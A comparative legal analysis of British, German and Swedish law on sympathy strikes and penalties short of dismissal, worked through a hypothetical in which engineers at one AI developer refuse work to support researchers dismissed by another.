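B still faces a risk if a union has officially called the action, because section 238 then bars unfair dismissal claims only if B treats everyone alike. If B dismisses the ringleaders and keeps the rest, or dismisses all forty and takes some of them back within three months, those who lost their jobs can ask a tribunal to decide whether their dismissal was fair. They might still lose, and at present most would need two years' service to bring the claim.

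B's safest legal course would be to dismiss all forty, but they are a tenth of its engineers, and executives in the industry compete hard for such people. B seems very unlikely to dismiss them over ten days' work on one product. A sensible employer would probably choose a milder penalty, such as a written warning, a smaller bonus or a less interesting project.

### *Mercer* and penalties short of dismissal

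Until recently British law did not stop employers from imposing such penalties even on lawful strikers. Fiona Mercer, a care worker and union representative, had helped to organise strikes at the charity that employed her. The charity suspended her on normal pay, but she lost the chance to earn overtime. She claimed that the charity had punished her for union activity.

Section 146 of the 1992 Act protected workers from penalties for union activities at an appropriate time. The Act also protected strikers from dismissal, but not from lesser penalties. In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that this gap was incompatible with the right to freedom of association in Article 11 of the European Convention. The court made a declaration of incompatibility instead of interpreting section 146 to cover strikers. Such a declaration leaves the law as it is but puts pressure on Parliament to change it.

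The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Lady Simler wrote that Article 11 does not oblige a state to protect every worker in all circumstances against any penalty, however slight. She thought an employer might sometimes be justified in penalising even a lawful striker, particularly one who broke the contract in a harmful or disruptive way. UK Labour Law Blog (2026) criticises this passage for confusing what the employer did to the worker with why the employer did it.

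Parliament went further than Lady Simler thought it had to. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added section 236A to the 1992 Act, giving workers a right not to suffer a detriment, meaning any kind of disadvantage, if their employer's sole or main purpose is to stop or deter them from taking protected industrial action or to penalise them for it. The section left later regulations to define which detriments count. In February 2026 the government asked whether it should list them or prohibit all detriments, and in June it chose to prohibit all. Most of the 38 employers' groups that replied wanted a list, but 10 preferred the complete prohibition.

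Courts are likely to interpret "detriment" broadly. According to UK Labour Law Blog, they will probably ask whether a reasonable worker might see the treatment as a disadvantage, so the right would cover a refused promotion, exclusion from important meetings and arguably even a worse office. At an AI developer, it would presumably also cover a cut in an engineer's computing power for research. Employers can still deduct pay for time on strike. For other detriments, A&O Shearman notes, compensation has no upper limit and can include a sum for injured feelings.

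A lawful striker's main difficulty will be proving the employer's purpose. If B cut an engineer's bonus after a strike and said her work had been poor, she would have to persuade a tribunal that this was not the main reason for the cut. According to the blog, the "sole or main purpose" test is too restrictive.

Section 236A would not protect the forty engineers. In June 2025 Lord Sharpe, a Conservative, proposed excluding secondary action from the new right. Leong replied that this was unnecessary, because section 224 already prohibited secondary action and section 236A "will not apply where the industrial action was unlawful secondary action", as Parallel Parliament reports. A minister's statement is not law, but this one follows from the section's wording, which covers only protected industrial action. Even if B told an engineer in writing that she had lost her promotion because of the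 refusal, she would have no claim under section 236A.

*Mercer* would not help her either. The case was about people who suffer for striking lawfully, and the court did not question the rules on which strikes are lawful.

### Which parts of the 2025 Act are in force

The Employment Rights Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. Some of its provisions took effect automatically two months later, as Mills & Reeve's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains, while others needed separate regulations. The table uses the dates in CMS's *Employment Rights Act tracker* (2026), last updated in mid-October. McDonald's *30th October 2026* (2026), published three days before that date, gave employers the same date for section 236A.

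| Change | Date of effect |
|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal for the whole length of protected industrial action | 18 February 2026 |
| Ten days' notice of industrial action instead of 14; a ballot result lasts twelve months instead of six | 18 February 2026 |
| Electronic and workplace ballots | 25 August 2026 |
| Six months instead of three to bring a tribunal claim | 1 October 2026 |
| Section 236A, against penalties short of dismissal | 30 October 2026 |
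| Right to claim ordinary unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years; no cap on the compensatory award | January 2027 |
| End of the 50% minimum turnout in strike ballots | No confirmed date |

These changes make it easier to call a lawful strike and safer to join one, but they do not amend section 224. They therefore widen the gap in legal protection between strikers in dispute with their own employer and those who act in sympathy.

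That gap will grow again in January, when the cap on the compensatory part of unfair dismissal awards is removed. The cap is currently a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. CMS expects its removal to matter most for senior staff who claim for lost bonuses and shares. An AI engineer dismissed during a lawful strike could then claim for unvested shares worth many times her salary. If she and all her colleagues were dismissed for sympathy action, she would normally have no unfair dismissal claim.

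### From 1906 to the failed repeal

The ban is more recent than many people assume. The Trade Disputes Act 1906 gave organisers their immunity, which covered sympathy action for most of the twentieth century. *Express Newspapers v McShane*, decided in December 1979, shows how broad it was. Journalists on provincial newspapers were on strike, and their union asked members at national papers, including the *Daily Express*, to refuse copy from the Press Association, a news agency that was still supplying the provincial papers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the organisers were protected as long as they honestly believed this would help the strikers.

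The *Express* journalists were asked to refuse one kind of work and carry on with the rest, much as B's engineers do in the test case. Under the law as it stood in 1979, a union that honestly thought a refusal at B would help the researchers would probably have had immunity.

Margaret Thatcher's government began to narrow the immunity within months. The Employment Act 1980 kept it mainly for action at direct suppliers or customers of the employer in dispute. This compromise allowed strikers to cut off an employer's trade but not to widen the dispute at will. B neither buys from A nor sells to it, so the organisers of the refusal would have lost their immunity under the 1980 Act. The Employment Act 1990 removed what was left of the immunity, apart from picketing, and the 1992 Act restated the rule as section 224.

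Tony Blair, who had attacked the ban so sharply in opposition, left it in place throughout his ten years as prime minister.

Hendy's amendment of July 2025 would have deleted section 224. It would also have changed the definition of a trade dispute to cover disputes between workers and "one or more employers", and let workers picket workplaces other than their own. Seven unions supported it, including those of train drivers, doctors and firefighters. Under the amendment, a union could have called B's engineers out on strike in support of the researchers, with a proper ballot and notice.

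The government opposed Hendy's amendment, and he withdrew it without a vote, not having expected to win. He also mentioned a less drastic option, which the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, had suggested after the P&O dismissals. It was that the government should try to agree with unions and employers on a permissible form of secondary action. The compromise of 1980 would be an obvious model. It might have let the port workers at Dover help the P&O seafarers, as ferries cannot sail without a port, but it would not change the legal position of B's engineers.

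### A fixed rule

A German court would consider how much the refusal harms B and whether a milder measure would have been enough. In Britain, neither factor affects whether the organisers have immunity. An engineer who stops work for an hour at a union's request is taking secondary action just as much as dockers who close a port for a month.

As in Sweden, a union benefits from knowing in advance whether its action is lawful, and a judge can decide an urgent case in an afternoon without guessing what a delayed product is worth. The drawback is that British law disregards the forty engineers' decision to limit their refusal to one product and ten days, and their offer to do other work. Their only legal reason to prefer a small protest to a large one is that B could claim less in damages.

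The amount of harm also makes no difference when a strike is lawful. Leong told the Lords that employers cannot breach the new duty in section 236A "proportionately" and that no legitimate business interest can excuse penalising a worker for protected action. If B's engineers had a trade dispute with B over their own pay and a union called a strike after a proper ballot, they could stop work on every product for months, and B could not ask a court to end the strike on the ground that the damage had become excessive.

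## The case for a proportionality test, and German law

On the night of 6 February 2004, about twenty employees of a German newspaper printing company stopped work for one shift to support editors at the newspaper's publisher, who were on strike for a new collective agreement. The printing company put its loss at €2,500 and sued the union. Germany's highest court for employment cases, the Federal Labour Court (BAG, after its German name), considered how much the stoppage had harmed the company and ruled for the union. In Britain, the union would have had no immunity, because this was secondary action. In Sweden, the size of the loss would not have mattered as long as the editors' strike was lawful.

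The argument for judging sympathy strikes case by case is that both sides have constitutional rights, and any fixed rule would disregard one side's. A ban would deny the union its freedom to act for its members even when the harm is trivial. If all sympathy strikes were allowed, the employer's right to run its business would go unprotected, even against a strike that does severe harm and has little connection to the main dispute. In *Rechtmäßigkeit eines Unterstützungsstreiks*, its ruling of 19 June 2007 on the printers' strike, the BAG concluded that there is no general answer to whether sympathy strikes are appropriate.

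The drawback of a proportionality test is uncertainty, which is what Swedish unions fear. Two lower courts found for the printing company, and the union did not learn that it had acted lawfully until three years and four months after the shift. A union that has to decide this week whether to call a strike cannot wait that long. A German union that guesses wrong does have some protection, because it owes damages for an unlawful strike only if its officials were at fault.

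### Strike law made by judges

German judges have written most of the country's strike law. Their starting point is Article 9(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which guarantees the right to form associations to protect and improve working and economic conditions. The courts understand this as a right of the associations as well as of individuals. It covers what unions and employers' associations typically do, above all negotiating collective agreements, and largely leaves them to choose their methods, including strikes.

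A constitutional right of this kind needs detailed rules because unions and employers both hold it and use it against each other. Parliament is mainly responsible for writing those rules but has left most of them unwritten. According to the BAG, labour courts cannot refuse to decide a case for that reason and must derive the rules from general principles.

The judges' main standard for strikes is proportionality, which they apply within the limit that they must not upset an existing balance of power. They found that asking only whether a strike keeps the two sides evenly matched was too abstract to decide most cases, since a union's strength depends on more factors than a court can survey.

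### The rule of 1985 and why it changed

On 5 March 1985 the BAG had held that sympathy strikes were generally unlawful. Volker Rieble (2008), a Munich law professor who thinks the old rule was right, explains the reasoning behind it in *Das neue Arbeitskampfrecht des BAG*. On this reasoning, strikes exist to bring about collective agreements, so they should take place only between the parties to the agreement and only in the area where it will apply. A union had to win there by its own strength, though it could try to persuade non-members in that area to join in.

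The judges of 1985 also thought that an employer outside the dispute needed more protection than one inside it, because an outside employer cannot end the strike by giving way. Swedish employers make the same complaint today.

Despite the German ban, a sympathy strike could be lawful if the two employers had close economic ties, or if the outside employer had given up its neutrality by interfering in the main dispute.

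The court changed its mind because the Federal Constitutional Court clarified in November 1995 that Article 9(3) covers everything unions typically do to improve working conditions. For years, many lawyers had mistakenly believed that it protected only the activities a union could not do without. On that view, a sympathy strike might fall outside the constitution's protection, and a court could then ban it without having to justify the ban. The Constitutional Court explained that whether an activity is indispensable matters only when someone wants to restrict it.

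After that, the BAG needed a justification for a general ban on sympathy strikes, and in 2007 it decided that there was none. Printers who strike in support of editors are helping to bring about a collective agreement, even though they are not usually trying to improve their own terms. The judges thought this especially clear when a union calls some of its members out on strike to support others. In the 1985 case, different unions had run the main dispute and the sympathy strike.

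### The printers' strike

The dispute concerned a newspaper group in north-west Germany. Its holding company wholly owned the printing company, which had about 190 employees, and also controlled the publisher. The printer and the publisher had been a single business until 1982 and still shared a managing director. The printing company was the only printer of the group's newspaper and earned about 60% of its turnover from that work.

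Early in 2004 the services union ver.di was seeking a new collective agreement for editors at daily newspapers. About forty of the publisher's editors struck from 12 January to 25 February. On 6 February ver.di called on the printing company's staff, whose own collective agreements were still in force, to join a "limited solidarity strike". About twenty of them stopped work that night.

The printing company relied on a rule of German civil law that protects an established business against unlawful interference, including unlawful strikes. The labour court in Oldenburg awarded it the €2,500 in October 2004, and the regional labour court of Lower Saxony rejected ver.di's appeal in March 2006. The BAG overturned both decisions, dismissed the claim and ordered the company to pay the costs of the whole case.

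### The test

Under the 2007 ruling, a sympathy strike is unlawful if any one of these is true:

- it is obviously unsuited to supporting the main dispute;
- it is obviously unnecessary for that purpose;
- it is inappropriate, meaning that it harms the outside employer too much even when the court gives full weight to the union's freedom to act.

Because of the word "obviously", a court can overrule the union on the first two requirements only when the union's judgement is plainly untenable. These requirements involve tactical predictions about whether a strike will put pressure on the other side and whether something milder would be enough. The BAG leaves those predictions to the union, because the freedom to choose methods would mean little if a judge could overrule the choice afterwards. The union has the same latitude in choosing which employer to strike against.

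A strike can therefore be suitable even if the outside employer cannot grant the demand. The judges pointed out that pressure can be psychological as well as economic. A show of solidarity may encourage the original strikers to hold out, and employers with business or regional ties usually have informal contacts through which one can put pressure on another. But if two employers are so far apart in industry, business or location that a strike at one obviously cannot influence the other, the court would suspect that the strike was merely a show of power.

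Similarly, a court may not tell a union to widen the main strike before calling a sympathy strike. The judges said a strike would be obviously unnecessary, for example, if the opponent is clearly willing to give the union what it wants, or if one union forces a sympathy strike on another that is running the main dispute and does not want the help.

The union has no such latitude on the last point, because how much harm an outsider should have to bear is a legal question that the court assesses for itself. The court must still take into account that strikes work by causing economic harm, so an employer's losses alone do not make a strike inappropriate. In practice, most of the argument in a German case will be about this step.

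### What the court weighs

The BAG gives the outside employer more protection than an employer in the main dispute, partly because a sympathy strike is aimed at the outside employer's business, whereas a rail strike hurts a station café only as a side effect.

How much more depends on the circumstances. The ruling names these:

- *The main strike.* If it is unlawful, the sympathy strike normally is too. The sympathy strike also cannot normally begin before the main strike or go on after it.
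- *Closeness.* It is easier to justify drawing in an employer that is near to the main dispute in industry, business or place. Economic ties count for a lot, especially membership of the same corporate group, because the parent company can use its influence to settle the main dispute. Supply, production and service relationships can also create close ties.
- *Neutrality.* An employer that has already interfered in the main dispute may have less claim to protection.
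- *Whose dispute it is.* A ban restricts a union more severely if the union is running the main dispute itself than if it only wants to help another union.
- *Length and scale.* These largely determine how badly the outsider suffers. A strike may become inappropriate if the weight of the whole conflict shifts significantly onto the outsider and the main dispute is no longer a serious one.

The last point concerns more than the amount of damage, because under the German system a union is expected to mobilise its members where it wants the agreement. A union that could not do so might be tempted to strike somewhere easier. The judges would not accept a sympathy strike as a substitute for a main strike.

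The printers' case was easy to decide on these factors. The editors' strike was lawful and under way, and ver.di ran both strikes. The two companies had the same parent, and the newspaper might not appear without its printers. Twenty people had missed one night shift. The printing company needed protection as an outsider, but the judges did not regard it as wholly unconnected to the dispute.

The ruling is less helpful for a harder case, because the court did not rank the factors or specify how long a strike can lawfully last when the connection is weak. Two competing AI developers with no common owner would be in the same industry but would lack the ties that made the printers' strike easy to defend.

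The judges tried to limit the uncertainty by tying every step of the test to the relationship between the sympathy strike and the main dispute, so that a court would not carry out an open-ended weighing of interests. A union therefore knows which facts to collect, but not how a judge will weigh them. The BAG never had to say where the limit was, because the strike before it involved twenty workers and one shift.

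### Why the peace obligation did not stop the strike

The printers had collective agreements in force, but the BAG held that such agreements do not normally rule out a sympathy strike. Every collective agreement in Germany includes a peace obligation, even if it is not written down. As in Sweden, this obligation covers only the matters that the agreement regulates, unless the parties agree on something wider.

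Printers who strike for the editors' agreement are not seeking to change their own terms, even if a good result for the editors would give the printers' union a useful precedent in its next negotiations.

An employer might suspect that the solidarity is a pretext and that its staff really want more money for themselves. The judges accepted that this could happen but would assume it only in very exceptional cases, because they normally judge a strike's aim by the union's formal decision to call it. Rieble finds this too trusting. He expects such pretexts to be among the few effective uses of sympathy strikes, since workers are far more willing to strike if they get something out of it.

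### Rieble's criticism

Rieble first objects that the court did not need to change the law. He argues that the printers' strike would also have been lawful under the 1985 rule, because both companies belonged to the same group. In his view, the judges made a political decision without showing that the old rule had caused any problem. He thinks only the court's Grand Senate, a larger panel for fundamental questions, could have made that decision, if the court could make it at all. He lists several other commentators who also called the decision political.

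He seems to be right about the printers. The old exception covered the same ties that made their strike appropriate. The ruling matters more for employers without such ties, who could once count on a general ban and now have to show that a particular strike went too far.

Rieble accepts that Article 9(3) covers sympathy strikes in principle, but argues that courts still have to decide how far the right should reach, and that confining strikes to the parties and area of the agreement was a sensible limit. He also complains that the BAG never called its earlier case law unconstitutional. This is a little unfair, because the BAG did write that a rule treating sympathy strikes as unlawful in principle would be an unjustified restriction of Article 9(3), which comes very close to saying so.

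Rieble's objection to the word "obviously" is harder to answer. The BAG took that standard from a 2004 decision in which the Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint about a 2003 BAG ruling. The BAG had allowed the strike in that case, so, as Rieble points out, the Constitutional Court had no reason to decide when labour courts may stop one. He reads the Constitutional Court's sentence as a description of what the BAG was already doing. If he is right, the constitution does not require German judges to give unions so much latitude, and a later court could give them less.

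The criticism that matters most to an employer like B is Rieble's argument that unions often call short strikes for their own benefit and at the opponent's expense. He says that a strike gives members a feeling of solidarity, keeps them in the union and attracts new ones, and that union representatives confirm this in conversation. He criticises the BAG for not dealing with the point. If the opponent is an employer outside the dispute, it pays for another organisation's recruitment and has no way to stop the strike.

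Defenders of the ruling can answer part of this from the judgment. Industrial action in Germany already affects people who cannot grant the demand. An employer may respond to a strike by locking out workers who do not belong to the union, although they cannot make the union settle. In the 2003 case, the BAG allowed a strike against a company that did not belong to the negotiating employers' association. The company could not grant the demand or influence the association through a member's vote, but it stood to benefit from the result.

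Labour lawyers sympathetic to sympathy strikes had also argued that unions do not normally burden themselves and their members with one unless they expect it to affect the main dispute. The BAG takes the same view, citing Wohlgemuth, who wrote about these strikes in 1980. Strikers lose wages, and the union usually pays them something from its funds. Rieble's point about recruitment is a good reply, because it gives the union another reason to bear the cost. But a union can have both reasons, and a strike that wins new members may still help the editors. The test can deal with the clearest abuse, a strike that obviously does nothing for the main dispute. A strike that helps the editors slightly and the union a great deal would probably pass the first two steps, so the employer would have to rely on the court's own weighing of the harm.

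How much this costs employers depends on how often it happens, and Rieble did not expect it to happen often. He argued that few people will give up pay for an agreement that does not cover them, that workers outside the union get no strike pay, and that colleagues who lose work because of the strike will soon turn against the strikers. In the BAG's cases of 1985, 2003 and 2007, only a few people stopped work, each time briefly. All of them were printers, who he suggests are particularly inclined to solidarity. His forecast dates from 2008 and rests on three cases, but it weakens his own complaint, because an employer that loses €2,500 has been made to pay only a small sum for someone else's dispute.

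### The Cologne ruling and the pending appeals

A sympathy strike normally depends on a lawful main strike, so an outside employer may also win by showing that even one demand in the main dispute is unlawful. BAG's *Streik* (2016) confirms that a strike is unlawful if any part of its aim breaches the peace obligation or the law on collective agreements, a rule German lawyers call the scrambled-egg theory.

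The most important recent case of this kind came out of the 2023 bargaining round in retail and wholesale. German law allows the labour ministry to declare a collective agreement generally binding, so that it also applies to employers and workers who don't belong to the organisations that signed it. Since 2014 both sides have had to apply for this together. The union ver.di was losing members, and online retailers without agreements were growing, so the union demanded that the employers apply jointly with it. According to *Allgemeinverbindlichkeit um jeden Preis* (von Grundherr, 2026), the strikes over this demand were the first in Germany that aimed to extend an agreement to outsiders.

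On 10 July 2025 the regional labour court in Cologne ruled on a claim for damages over a sympathy strike (case 8 SLa 582/24). LAG Köln's *Newsletter Landesarbeitsgericht Köln Ausgabe 2. Halbjahr 2025* (2025) gives three main points:

- A union may strike for a promise between the two bargaining parties, as well as for rules that apply directly to individual jobs, if the promise concerns working and economic conditions.
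- A joint application to make an agreement generally binding can be a lawful aim.
- A union may be able to avoid paying for a loss by arguing that it would have caused the same loss by acting lawfully.

The first point could matter for a union that wants an undertaking about staff who have already been dismissed. The third is hard to reconcile with the 2016 ruling, in which the BAG rejected a union's argument that it would have called the strike even without the unlawful demand. The court considered that this would have been a different strike. None of the three points changes the factors the BAG set out in 2007.

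The regional court in Nuremberg had already accepted the same aim on 8 April 2025 (LArbG Nürnberg, 2025). The claimant had sought damages over a strike that had ended, and the court held the strike lawful. Von Grundherr, a lawyer who thinks both courts were wrong, remarks that the Cologne court copied from the Nuremberg court.

Her main objection is that the law requires each side to judge for itself whether an agreement needs extending. She argues that a strike cannot change an association's honest opinion, even if it forces the association to give in. The two courts replied that the statute does not mention strikes or require the application to be voluntary. They also feared that an association could otherwise block an extension for irrelevant reasons even when the public interest called for it.

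She also argues that employers have less reason to join an association if its agreements bind everyone anyway, so the strike forces the association to help undermine itself. The courts answered that any concession in bargaining can cost an association members. That is true, but it does not answer her further objection that a union has no right to use strikes to fix conditions for employers outside the dispute. The employers she has in mind could have an agreement imposed on them for years, if the ministry approved it, while Rieble's outside employer loses a shift.

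Both cases are now before the BAG, which plans to hear them together. Von Grundherr reported that it had not set a date as of mid-January 2026, and it does not appear to have ruled by early December. Employers had also asked courts for urgent orders to stop the 2023 strikes, and the results varied from place to place. If the BAG rejects the demand for a joint application, sympathy strikes in support of it would normally be unlawful too, even if they were as short as the printers' night shift.

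## Whether a dispute over dismissals can be supported lawfully

In Germany and Sweden, B's engineers normally cannot lawfully support a strike at A by refusing work if the strike itself is unlawful. A judge would therefore first consider whether A's own staff could lawfully strike to get the three researchers their jobs back.

Assume for now that A and B are in the same country, and that a union at A calls a strike with that single demand. In Germany the strike would probably be unlawful. In Sweden it would be unlawful if the union was using it to win a legal argument about the dismissals. In Britain it would be lawful, but that does not help B's engineers.

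### Germany: a strike must aim at a collective agreement

German courts protect strikes because unions need them to obtain collective agreements. The BAG protected the printers' stoppage in 2007 because it supported the editors' demand for such an agreement. A demand to take back three people is different because meeting it would reverse decisions A has already made and set no rule for anyone else.

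Labour courts also exist to hear this kind of complaint. A German employee normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal, and if she wins, the court declares that the dismissal did not end her employment. If her colleagues could strike over the same dismissal, A might have to give way even where a judge would have ruled in A's favour. The lawyers Fingerle and Schubert (2023), writing about staff dismissed by a bicycle delivery service, cite the BAG's ruling of 7 June 1988 for the related principle that industrial action is a means of settling conflicts of interest.

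The restriction to collective agreements has critics. Eurofound's *German strike legislation does not fulfil standards European Social Charter* reports that the Council of Europe, in a 1998 recommendation, found German strike law out of line with the Charter. The BAG mentioned this criticism in 2007 but did not have to answer it, because the editors were seeking a collective agreement anyway.

Unions may still strike over dismissals if they demand rules governing them, though this can go wrong, as it did in BAG's *Streik um Firmentarifvertrag* (2002). In 1999 a city transferred most of its shares in a waste plant to a holding company. The union ÖTV demanded a company agreement that would permanently rule out dismissals for business reasons. Its strike shut the plant from 21 June to 4 August 2000, and the plant's operator signed an agreement giving the union most of what it wanted. A week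 later the operator sued the union, eventually putting its loss at almost six million marks.

The BAG held the union liable. It accepted that a union may in principle strike for a company agreement, even against a member of an employers' association. But the plant already applied the association's agreements, which dealt exhaustively with protection against dismissal, so the union could not strike for more protection while they were in force. The union had also made demands that no strike could lawfully pursue, such as a promise by the company never to leave its employers' association.

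A union at A would therefore need to check whether an existing agreement covers dismissals. An AI developer may well have no agreement, in which case this obstacle does not arise.

A union may also respond to one particular event. On 24 April, BAG (2007) allowed strikes for an agreement compensating staff for the harm done by a specific restructuring, and held that courts do not review the size of such demands. The union at A could argue that an agreement on the consequences of three dismissals is much the same. A seems to have the better argument, which is that a restructuring agreement sets general terms, such as severance pay by length of service, whereas this one would concern three named people whom A accuses of misconduct.

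The union might do better to demand that A promise to rehire the three researchers. The Cologne ruling of 2025, now under appeal, allows strikes for some promises between the bargaining parties. Even if the BAG upholds the ruling, A could object that the union was using a strike to overturn dismissals that they should have challenged in court.

### Sweden's 2019 law

Until August 2019, Swedish workers without a collective agreement could strike over a legal dispute, because no statute prohibited it. Workers with an agreement could not strike over what it meant or whether someone had broken it. In 2018 the three main union confederations and the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise asked the government to extend the peace obligation to everyone. These organisations had largely followed such rules among themselves for years, but some independent unions had not.

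The resulting law, Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2019:503* (2019), added two sections to the Co-Determination Act. Section 41 d concerns employers that already have a collective agreement. If a union wants something on a matter which that agreement regulates, it may take action only if it:

- has made the decision properly under its own rules;
- is seeking a collective agreement with the employer;
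- has first negotiated over its demands;
- does not insist that its agreement displace the existing one.

These conditions do not apply to sympathy action in support of a lawful strike. B's engineers therefore do not have to seek an agreement with B, even if B already has one with another union.

Section 41 e matters more for dismissals. It forbids "industrial action aimed at exerting pressure in a legal dispute", as translated in lagstiftning.codeberg.page's *Section 41e of The Swedish Co-Determination Act*. (Where the Act makes industrial action that breaks this rule unlawful, the translation wrongly has "collective agreement".) The ban applies to employers as well as employees, with or without a collective agreement.

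The government's bill *Utökad fredsplikt på arbetsplatser där det finns kollektivavtal och vid rättstvister* (Regeringen, 2019) defines a legal dispute as one under civil law in which either party relies on a legal ground, such as a statute or a contract. A court can typically settle such a dispute in the end. One of the bill's examples is a dispute under the Employment Protection Act, which governs dismissals. If the union at A strikes to make A admit that it had no lawful reason to dismiss the researchers, section 41 e bans the strike.

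The one exception is for blockades to collect unpaid wages. It applies only if the employer owes the money for work already done and does not contest the debt. A union could use such a blockade if A admitted owing the researchers their last month's salary and did not pay, but not to get them their jobs back.

The government argued that a party to a legal dispute might give up a right it had because it could not afford a strike, and thought this unacceptable when the courts could decide the dispute. A local branch of the union Seko objected that the ban would leave unions unable to act against an employer that dismissed their representatives to put pressure on them. The government replied that such representatives have strong protection and can go to court.

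That reply is not entirely satisfying, because under the Employment Protection Act an employer that loses in court can still pay damages instead of taking the employee back. Damages can reach 32 months' pay for a long-serving employee, but a leading AI developer could easily afford that for three people.

The union at A might try to avoid the ban by making no legal claim, saying that the dismissals may well have been lawful but that it wants the researchers back anyway. A court would then have no point of law to decide, and the dispute would look like one of interests. However, the definition covers a legal ground relied on by *either* party, so A could answer that it dismissed the three under their contracts, which makes the dispute a legal one. In the consultation on the bill, the Swedish Union of Journalists warned that employers would make creative arguments for treating conflicts as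 legal disputes. The union at A would be in a much weaker position if the researchers had sued, since a strike would then put pressure on A in a pending case.

A union's aims are often mixed. The Swedish government cites a National Mediation Office finding that unions giving notice of action against employers with an agreement quite often had both kinds of dispute in mind. In such cases, the Labour Court asks how much each aim contributed to starting and continuing the action. If the action is permissible as ordinary union pressure, an additional aim that would be unlawful by itself does not make the action unlawful. German law is much stricter, because under the scrambled-egg theory one unlawful demand can make the whole strike unlawful.

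Unlike section 41 d, section 41 e does not exempt sympathy action. An exemption is probably unnecessary, because people who support a main strike over new terms are not taking sides in a legal dispute, and the law already forbids supporting a main strike that breaks section 41 e.

### Britain: a lawful strike at A, and none at B

British law is the most generous of the three to A's own staff. Under section 244 of the 1992 Act (*Part V Industrial action*), a trade dispute can be about discipline or the "termination or suspension of employment" of one or more workers, so a single dismissal is enough. The three researchers still count as A's workers for this purpose because their dismissal gave rise to the dispute.

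The union at A does not have to ask for a collective agreement. After a proper ballot and notice, A's staff could strike for reinstatement while the researchers pursued claims over the same dismissals in an employment tribunal. This is useful because tribunals can order reinstatement but rarely do.

However, the dispute must be between workers and "their employer", and B's engineers do not work for A. Section 224 leaves the engineers' refusal unprotected even if the strike at A is lawful.

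### If A's staff strike for new rules

Suppose instead that A's staff ask for a collective agreement that states which outside safety organisations they may talk to and what they may disclose. The agreement would also require A to give written reasons before dismissing anyone over such contacts, and to let a panel that includes union members hear the case.

No court could tell A what these rules should be, so this is an interests dispute. In their letter, the staff dismissed by OpenAI asked for something closer to this demand than to reinstatement.

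In Germany, a strike for such an agreement would probably be lawful if no existing agreement covered the same subjects. Dismissal procedure is an ordinary subject for bargaining. The rules on outside contacts should qualify too, because they define what employees may do and what A may punish them for. Adding a demand that A keep its models monitorable would be riskier, because A would argue that this concerns its products and not anyone's employment. Under the scrambled-egg theory, one unlawful demand makes the whole strike unlawful, so the union's lawyers would probably advise leaving out both monitorability and the reinstatement of the three researchers, even though their dismissal provoked the strike.

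The Swedish position depends on which agreements A has already signed:

- *None.* This is the easiest case. As Hansson notes, action to obtain a collective agreement is generally lawful, except against one-person and family businesses.
- *One with the same union.* The union may not strike over matters the agreement settles. But suppose it asked during the negotiations for a say over how A ends employment or runs its business, and the agreement does not expressly deal with that. The union may then still strike over it. In practice this right is often missing, because most unions sign agreements with a complete peace obligation.
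- *One with another union.* If that agreement regulates the matter, the four conditions in section 41 d apply. The union's demands must be specific enough for A to know how to avoid the strike. If the union later adds reinstatement as a new condition for ending it, without having negotiated over that, the strike becomes unlawful.

A Swedish union can also bargain over more than a German union can safely demand, because the Co-Determination Act provides for agreements on how the employer directs the work and runs the business. Such an agreement might cover monitorability. The Labour Court also tolerates mixed aims, so a union that mainly wanted new rules could probably also say it wanted the researchers back, provided it had raised this in the negotiations.

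In Britain, a strike for the new rules could also be lawful, because section 244 covers procedures relating to discipline and dismissal. But B's engineers could not lawfully support this strike either.

In Germany and Sweden, B's engineers would have a main strike to support, but they would have to change their demand. In the test case, they refuse to work until A reinstates the three researchers. If A's staff are striking for rules on reporting and dismissal, B's engineers should instead say that they are supporting that strike. In Germany, the wording of the union's formal decision matters more than what individual engineers post online. A could still offer the researchers their jobs back as part of a settlement.

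### If nobody at A is striking

A strike at A may never happen, because the remaining staff may be too afraid for their own jobs.

In Germany, a sympathy strike then has no main strike to support. A sympathy strike cannot normally outlast the main strike, so B's engineers could refuse work for ten days only if A's staff were on strike for at least that long. A token strike by five people at A would not be enough if most of the conflict took place at B.

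Without a main strike to support, the refusal is only a protest. In 2007 the BAG did not decide whether a union's constitutional freedom covers strikes that only express protest or sympathy and have no link to a strike for a collective agreement. B's engineers could argue in court that it does, but they could not count on winning.

In Sweden, section 41 e could also apply to the engineers themselves, since they would be demanding that A give way over the dismissals. According to Regeringen, the section applies to action meant to influence a party to a legal dispute in order to push through one's position in it. The engineers could argue that B is not a party and that they have no legal claim of their own. This argument is weak, because their whole aim is to influence A, which is a party.

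But a Swedish union could act without anyone at A stopping work, by declaring an employment blockade of A until A signed an agreement on reporting and dismissal. The union may not even need members at A, since the 2019 law gives a union the right to negotiate with an employer where it has no members before taking action. If the blockade was lawful, B's engineers could support it.

In Britain, a trade dispute can exist without a strike, so the researchers' dispute with A would already count as one, but this does not change the legal position of B's engineers.

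### When A is in California

The EU's Rome II Regulation provides that liability for damage caused by industrial action normally depends on the law of the country where the action takes place. If B's engineers refuse work in Stockholm and B sues their union, the union's liability therefore depends on Swedish law. This is so even though A's dismissals might well fall under US law, as OpenAI's do.

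A companion regulation, Rome I, covers employment contracts. Even if B's contracts with its engineers specify Californian law, the engineers keep the mandatory protections of the law of the place where they usually work. Britain kept both regulations in its own law after leaving the EU. The location of the dismissals affects only the main dispute, and B's engineers cannot rely on any extra protection that Americans might have.

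A's Californian staff would look first to the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A joint protest against a colleague's dismissal can qualify. But the act doesn't cover supervisors, managers or independent contractors, which could exclude many senior people at an AI developer. It also generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work but refuse part of their work, so forty engineers in San Francisco who did what B's engineers do could lose their protection. And it forbids unions to pressure a neutral employer, for example by striking, to stop doing business with the employer in dispute. This ban may not fit the test case exactly, because A and B do no business with each other, but few American unions would want to risk a court case over it.

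American employers can also usually dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a contract or statute forbids the particular reason. This could help the engineers in Sweden. If the researchers accept that A was legally entitled to dismiss them, the demand for reinstatement is easier to present as an interests dispute, because nobody is disputing a point of law. If they claim that A punished them for whistleblowing, the dispute becomes a legal one again.

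In Sweden, section 42 a relaxes the ban on organising or supporting unlawful action in conflicts abroad. In 2019 parliament extended this exception to cover the rule against displacing an existing agreement, but not section 41 e. A ministry memorandum, *Ds 2018:40* (2018), states that international sympathy action would be unaffected, but this statement comes before its discussion of legal disputes.

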